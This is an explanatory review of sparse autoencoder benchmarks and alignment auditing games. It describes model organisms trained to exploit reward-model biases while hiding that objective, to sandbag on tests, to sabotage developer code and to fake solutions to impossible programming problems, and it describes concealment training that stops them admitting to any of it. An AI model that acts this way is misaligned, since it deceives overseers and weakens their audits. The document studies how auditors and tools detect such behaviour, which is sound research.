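A circuit-finding tool selects from a known list of components, such as attention heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a harder task because it must learn the feature directions itself, and nobody has a list of the true ones for a language model. Researchers have therefore simulated activations from features they chose, trained SAEs on those activations, and checked how many of the features the SAEs recovered.

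### Superposition and SAE training

A list of 768 activations can have at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network holds more features than that in superposition, some of their directions must overlap. For example, three features A, B and C might lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If A and C are both active with strength 1, their sum is exactly the activation that B would produce alone with strength 1. But if each feature is rarely active, B alone is the more likely explanation, because it needs only one active feature instead of two.

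SAEs rely on this preference for few active features. An encoder turns the activations *a* into a list of strengths *f*, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activations as *â*:

*f* = σ(*W*₁(*a* − *b*) + *c*)
*â* = *W*₂*f* + *b*

The *W*s are tables of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry in *f* is a latent, and the matching column of *W*₂ is its direction. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

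loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ*S*

The first term is the reconstruction error. *S* is a penalty for active latents, such as the sum of their strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some SAEs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the *k* strongest latents on every input, while BatchTopK keeps *k* per input on average. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

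This loss doesn't include the true features, and it can favour the wrong ones. Suppose a "poodle" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, and their directions are at right angles. When both have strength 1, two correct latents have a total strength of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activation just as well with a strength of 1.41, so it gets a lower penalty. This problem is called feature absorption.

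### A simulator with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a simulator with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. For each sample, the simulator picks which features are active, gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions, weighted by strength.

Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. In such a tree, "golden retriever" would be active only if "dog" was, and "dog" only if "animal" was. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", are never active together. Target activation rates range from 0.05% to 40% of samples, and about 34 features are active at once.

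The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to have a latent for every feature.

The main recovery score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine, and averages the cosines, ignoring minus signs. Here is an invented example with three features and three latents:

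| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Feature C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best pairing is A with latent 1, B with latent 3 and C with latent 2, which gives (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.67. If each latent were instead paired with its closest feature, the average would be 0.90, even though two latents recover A and none recovers C. On SynthSAEBench, random directions would score about 0.15 at most.

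A second score, F1, measures whether each latent is active at the right times. It combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72.

### Better reconstruction, worse recovery

The two most interesting designs in the comparison were Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096, which encourages it to learn general features first. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts what each one explains before picking the next.

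Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with an F1 of up to 0.88, although they were poor at reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs were the best at reconstruction, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have favored them even though they recovered the features poorly.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, which made reconstruction worse for every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's reconstruction improved, but it recovered the features less well. When a small space contains thousands of directions, a flexible enough search can find some combination that fits almost any activation, whether or not those features were active.

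The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on the simulated activations, with the correct answers as labels. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

SAEs trained on language models show similar patterns. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for such SAEs, but reconstruct activations poorly, and matching pursuit SAEs do the reverse. This is some evidence that the simulator is realistic, though its designers already knew these patterns when they built it.

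### Is the simulator a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test", arguing that an SAE architecture that fails it has little chance of working on real language models. SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, which is true by design in the simulator but may be false in real models.

The argument works only if the simulator is no harder than a real model in other ways, but it might be harder. On average, the cosine between a simulated feature and its closest neighbour is 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about that much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. With 6,000 dimensions or more, even ten trillion features would overlap less. An SAE could therefore fail on the simulator because of crowding that large models don't have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso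 acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy.

A poor score may also be a poor guide to what SAEs can do with better training. The blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes telling Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the scores and leaving it to run experiments. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with some suggestions from Chanin, it raised F1 to 0.97, level with the classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes came from a 2010 algorithm that Chanin had not heard of.

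Chanin suspects that some of these gains are specific to this simulator. On language models, the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best in the simulator, and at gentler settings any benefit was hard to tell from noise.

MCC may be hard to raise much further. To estimate the limit, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature strengths, as if it had a perfect encoder, and it reached an MCC of about 0.87. Copying 4,096 of the true directions would score 1. The reconstruction loss seems to pull the learned directions away from the true ones, because a small dictionary can reduce its error by mixing in features it has no room for.

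A newer method has improved results on both simulated and real data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two features' directions partially overlap, a single-layer encoder can't always calculate the exact probability that one of them is active. The paper's method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments to the latents, so that evidence for one feature can reduce the strength of another that would explain the same activation. On simulated data, its advantage over ordinary SAEs grew as the features overlapped more. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat the other SAEs in two standard tests, and in one it matched SAEs trained on over 1,000 times as much text. This suggests that simulators can help researchers find better methods, if the tests on real models measure what they should.

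### A plainer simulation

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler simulator with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct level of sparsity and 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the planted signal was strong enough to find.

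In a more realistic version, some features were active on about 6% of samples and others on only three in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because some features are active far more often than others. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore capture most of the activity in a network while missing most of its features. That might be fine for summarising typical behaviour, but not for finding a feature that is rarely active.

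Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK did best again, with an average cosine of 0.64 when 20 latents were active and 0.83 when 100 were. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best, but they didn't test TopK, they used a somewhat different score, and they changed Matryoshka's training to stop latents from going unused. As with the Golden Spike data, which design did best depended on how each team ran the comparison. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, the designs that reconstructed better generally also recovered more, so better reconstruction doesn't always come with worse recovery.

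### Random baselines on a real model

On a real language model nobody can count the recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether training an SAE fully gives better results than leaving part of it random. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and made three handicapped versions:

- frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay random
- soft-frozen decoder: each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point
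- frozen encoder: the weights that decide when each latent is active stay random, apart from its threshold

The results for BatchTopK were:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent can identify a concept, such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The researchers also had one language model describe each latent and another use that description to predict when the latent would be active. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

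Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this, but their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. Across two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

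The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but partial alignment could be enough to score well.

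In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on these random models produced latents that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. The later version of the study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), limits this finding to "many settings". As with the random BERT model, the latents could reflect real patterns in the text without being evidence that the model had learned anything.

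### Using planted features to test the tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check the metrics themselves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the simulator, with five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and compared how three SAEBench metrics ranked them with their true quality. The metrics were:

- sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept
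- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples where every doctor is male, then checks whether switching off the latents for the unwanted concept removes the bias

Each metric can be computed with few latents (1 for probing, 10 for the others) or many (16 for probing, 500 for the others). The table shows the rank correlation with MCC, where +1 means the metric and MCC give the same ranking and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

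| Metric | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, common features | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Probing, rare features | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | +0.42 | +0.71 |
| SCR, common features | +0.65 | −0.64 |

The rare features are a negative control. Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, so its score on the rarer ones shouldn't depend on its quality. Probing passed this check. TPP failed it, because its scores tracked true quality more closely on the rare features than on the common ones.

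Chanin also made a perfect SAE as a positive control, by copying the true directions and strengths of the first 4,096 features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the usual setting of 10 latents. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP and SCR at 500 latents also fell during training for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, so their problems weren't limited to the simulator. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

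Probing was the best of the three. It can identify a bad SAE, but it is too easy a test to distinguish between good ones. Probes using 16 latents identified single common features with over 99% accuracy on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin then varied the simulator, for example by making features more common. Across these variations, the rank correlation between SCR and MCC at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. But each variation had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can change a lot by chance.

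The simulator can't test the editing metric or the one based on written descriptions, because it has no language model to edit and no text to describe. Chanin tested both on a real SAE by shuffling its decoder directions among the latents. The editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the probing and description scores didn't change, because they depend only on the encoder. This helps explain why SAEs with a frozen decoder did so well at probing in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, where the encoder could still learn.

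Chanin also tried an SAE with entirely random weights and the usual number of active latents. It scored clearly below the trained one on probing, editing and the descriptions. These metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, though they are less reliable at distinguishing it from one that is only partly random.

### What if features are not directions?

Both simulators represent every feature as a single straight direction, the same assumption SAEs make. But a real network might, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and an SAE would have to cover that circle with several latents. A test made only of straight directions would not show this problem, and it could favour SAEs over tools designed for other shapes.

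Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs had trouble even though the simulated features were directions. People often explain the failures of SAEs on language models by saying that real features aren't directions, and the simulator results show that this can't be the only cause. The reply is a good answer to why SAEs fail, but it doesn't show that the best SAE on a simulator will also be best on a real model, or that a high score on the simulator means much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plan to add curved features, though they expect these to be difficult to score.

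Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their independent features, saying that a more realistic simulation would only be harder. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features vary more in strength, every SAE's MCC went up, though F1 went down.

A simulation is more convincing when researchers confirm its predictions on real models. To investigate why some SAEs have many "dead" latents, which are never active, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, simulated activations with a constant offset. They found that a larger offset, relative to the normal variation, produced more dead latents. The same relationship held across 454 layers of real models, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two kinds of dead latent. On AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model, subtracting the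 average activation beforehand reduced dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. SynthSAEBench adds only a tiny constant offset, so it would probably not have revealed this problem.

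## Can auditors find a behaviour that was trained into a model?

People who check a language model before its release look for things it shouldn't do, such as misleading its users or sabotaging its developer's code. Researchers test how well such checks work with an auditing game. A red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model. A blue team, also called the auditors, gets the model and a set of tools and has to find the behaviour without being told what it is.

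The planted answer is a behaviour, so the game can't test whether auditors understand the mechanism behind it. The result depends on the auditors' skill as well as their tools.

Researchers first ran contests of this kind on image classifiers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer when a trigger appears in the picture. They judged interpretability tools by whether the output helped people identify the trigger. They were most interested in tools that generate their own images, because a tool that analyses an existing collection can miss a trigger that isn't in it. A later contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), included four trojans whose triggers stayed secret until the end. One made the classifier label pictures containing a spoon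 as a lawn mower.

### A model with a secret objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game that many later ones build on. The planted objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that the training can favour high-scoring ones. The red team first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as higher scores for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

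Four human teams investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. The model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the training on answers, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

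Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. Both techniques revealed almost nothing in the copy. A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features was active at the words where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place. But the feature was also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They didn't run a game with the copy, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors who didn't know the answer.

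### Why people can play only once

Auditors who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, so one team can't be used to compare two tools on it. Using new auditors for each test doesn't help much, because auditors differ in skill and, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. For example, three wins out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

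Anthropic's solution was to replace the people with agents, language models that can use tools and investigate on their own. An agent can start every game from the same state, with no memory of the last one. Researchers can then measure a tool's uplift, the difference it makes to the success rate. If agents win 30 of 100 games without a tool and 45 of 100 with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

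A single agent won the Marks game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a program for searching the model's training data were key to winning. An outside auditor might not have that data.

The agents might score lower on an unfamiliar game, because the researchers developed and tested them on the same one. The agents also made mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

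### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool might happen to suit one planted objective, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another presents fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real.

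The team planted each behaviour in four models. They trained half of the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then used one of two kinds of concealment training to teach each model not to admit to it. Without concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the team's summary of the project. The more effective kind of concealment training reduced both figures to 2% or less.

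The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most setups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times per model in each of 13 setups, for a total of 896 runs per setup.

The most successful tools work without access to the model's activations. Text completion has the model continue text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and passes all the responses to the agent.

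| Extra tool | Success rate | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Without scaffolding, the first three tools did not help. Five of the 13 setups used white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but made little difference or slightly lowered it on models with other training.

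Some of the uplift from scaffolding may come from asking the model more questions. The team limited the agent's writing to 25,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) per investigation, but this limit didn't include what the tools returned. A scaffolded tool could therefore supply many more of the model's responses than ordinary chat. Testing a scaffolded version of ordinary chat would help show how much this matters, but the team didn't do so. Petri comes closest, though most of its standard scenarios involve chances to commit sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resemble that.

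*Pando* was designed to avoid a similar problem, in which a tool seems to reveal what auditors could have learned by asking the model. Each of its 720 models follows a planted decision rule. Every auditing agent sees the same ten decisions by a model, with or without the output of one tool, and predicts the model's other decisions. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking for an explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in either case.

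### When the evidence is there but the agent misses it

The AuditBench team also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked a language model, which knew the planted behaviour, whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's performance, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. A judge who knows the answer can easily recognise a relevant clue, but an auditor may have to pick it out from hundreds of others.

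The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate problems that weren't there.

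Even when an agent looked at the right evidence, it could draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was cheating on tests. In another case, Petri's reports described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

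The tools sometimes worked as intended. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap may narrow as agents improve. That seems likely for a small model like Haiku 4.5, but stronger agents don't always benefit from these tools either. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misread what a function called randomNum(max, min) does, but it did so in only 1 of 30 after "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers asked agents to predict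 whether such changes to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve the predictions, even when the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All three kinds of tool had helped in auditing games, so this result raises the possibility that planted behaviours are unusually easy for them to reveal. But the task was also different, because these agents could already see the odd behaviour and had to predict what affected it, while an auditor in a game has to discover the behaviour. A tool that shows which topics a model is representing could help an auditor discover a behaviour without revealing much about its causes.

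### The sealed envelope

Physicists have used secret tests to check whether a whole scientific collaboration would recognise a discovery. The LIGO and Virgo detectors use lasers to look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that arise, for example, when two black holes merge. Physicists test the detectors by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. They usually mark these fake signals, called injections, in the data. In a blind injection, a few people add fake signals in secret and put the details in an envelope.

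On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes how the researchers treated it as real, although they all knew it might be fake. They asked astronomers to point telescopes at its apparent source, and calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years. They drafted a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was an injection. The published results, *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), left it out and reported no gravitational waves.

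An announced injection can show that the instruments and software work, but not what people will do when they don't know whether a signal is real. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), which describes an earlier round of blind injections, lists testing "decision processes" as one of their purposes. Analysts who know that a signal is fake don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, whether an equipment fault could explain the signal, or when to alert other astronomers.

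The envelope could also have been empty, so the analysts could not assume there was anything to find. AuditBench is less strict in this respect, because its instructions tell the agent to identify "the planted behaviour".

The planted signal had mistakes, much like the mirror-image ERCC controls. The analysts had concluded that two black holes merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the signal was supposed to represent a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Its makers had used old software with two bugs. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right answer.

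The earlier round shows how easily a blind test can be wasted. One injection coincided with strong ground vibrations at one of the detectors, so a data-quality check excluded it from the main list of events, as *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains. The analysts planned to look through the excluded events for anything important, but they learned the details of the injection first. They found the signal afterwards, but could no longer test whether they would have followed it up correctly without knowing the answer.

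### Models with nothing planted

Most auditing games measure recall but provide little information about false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and a run succeeds if one of the ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. As in other hybrid tests, guesses that do not match the planted behaviour are hard to score because they may describe real oddities in the original Llama model.

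A few studies include clean models as negative controls. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three clean ones with harmless features that might look suspicious. The auditors had 160 person-hours in the first phase and another 80 in the second, when they could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

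| Model | What the red team did | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it sandbag on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean, but sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean, but a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the auditors were right only about Oak, but they wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In phase two they were right about Cedar and Maple, scoring two out of five, while calling every model clean would have scored three.

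The most useful technique was to train a model briefly on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved a clean model too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. They also think the auditors would probably have corrected their verdicts on Oak and Yew if they had had more time.

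The red team designed these models to cause false alarms, so the game's false-alarm rate of 67–100% on clean models is closer to a worst case than to the usual rate.

Anthropic got a much better result in an easier test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it from auditors, and included two clean models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

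The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The auditor found the examples by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

The clean models made this game harder because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the clean models had behaved as well as the released ones, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. A game's difficulty depends on its negative controls as well as its planted behaviours. There were no false alarms, but with only two clean models this is weak evidence, since the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 78%.

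The largest number of clean controls comes from a study of medical prediction models, which are much simpler than language models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after a stroke. They made 24 flawed copies, for example by lowering the predicted risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times by requesting predictions. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws and said the list of problems could be empty.

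It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. On average it listed 17.3 problems for a clean model and 10.0 for a flawed one. The planted flaw nearly always came first on the list. With a clean model, the first item usually failed a check against the model's predictions.

Liu and Yang could measure false alarms even on the flawed models, because a program could test these reports on the models themselves. About 60% of the reports it could check failed, but most of the failed reports described a real effect that was smaller than the threshold. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no such effect at all.

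Checking a report that a language model subtly favours one country is harder, but researchers already have a way to do it. AuditBench tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, to confirm that the model had learned it. The same kind of test could show which of an agent's other guesses are also true.

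## Does the way a behaviour was planted decide the result?

A released model that flatters its users probably learned to do so from a large and varied set of training data. Researchers who want a flattering model for an auditing game usually take a finished model and train it a little more on a narrow set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. If a tool detects the planted flattery more easily than it would detect natural flattery, the model organism isn't commutable, and the tool's score in the game is too high. Spike-ins have the same problem when sequencing captures them differently from a cell's own RNA.

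Clinical laboratories check whether a control behaves like a real sample by measuring it alongside fresh serum. Interpretability researchers rarely know the right answer for a natural behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from comparing planted behaviours with each other. If two models behave alike but the planted behaviour is far easier to identify with the same tool in one than in the other, they can't both be good stand-ins for a model that learned the behaviour naturally.

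### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 organisms built from seven language models. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees, from invented documents. Six had learned to give bad advice, six gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

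The team ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the planted behaviour. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the passages.

They turned the average into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. At the most revealing of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the organism's training. For the cat-loving model, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added the average to the organism's activations while it wrote. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cat coffee.

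A GPT-5 agent worked out the general aim of the training for 91% of the organisms when it saw these results and could send the models five prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents better by favouring baking words whatever the input. To test this, the team restored the original model's activations only along the direction of the average difference. For all three base models, this made the organisms worse at predicting their training documents. For two of the three, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, so the constant bias towards the training topic helped only on the narrow training data.

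Broad training, such as turning a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that relies on these traces could therefore fail on a behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training.

Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One part ordinary text to ten parts planted documents made a clear difference, and with equal parts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of ordinary text that removed the traces also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so the traces may have faded partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

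### The same behaviour planted seven ways

To remove that ambiguity, researchers need organisms that show the same behaviour equally often. AuditBench used more than one training method but didn't match the strength of the behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues matched it in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They made 61 organisms, including repeats.

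They used three kinds of training after the model's normal training had finished:

- demonstrations, or example answers that show the quirk
- invented documents, such as news articles, with the quirk woven in
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other

They did each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they reran the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs changed or added. This is closer to how a real model might pick up a quirk, from a small part of its normal training data.

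The team adjusted the amount and intensity of training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, nearly all within about six percentage points of the integrated version. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because a language model could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers alone.

One of their tools was the logit lens, which turns activations from partway through a model into next-word predictions by treating them as if they came from the last layer. They applied it to the difference between each organism and its original. The score is the share of predicted probability given to words related to the quirk. Here are the results for the submarine quirk in OLMo.

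| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Demonstrations with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the model with the highest score mentioned submarines slightly less often. A developer who tested the logit lens on only one of these five models could have concluded either that it works well or that it hardly works.

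The other main tools were activation oracles, steering (adding the difference to the model's activations while it generates text) and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for what later layers do. The ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk and the tool. The most consistent pattern was that integrated DPO gave roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering, for every quirk and both base models.

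The logit lens on the Italian food quirk was an exception, with the integrated model scoring highest. But that score came from a layer where the logit lens's scores generally didn't exceed the noise. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise with a sensible negative control, in which the judge for one quirk scored models that had a different quirk.

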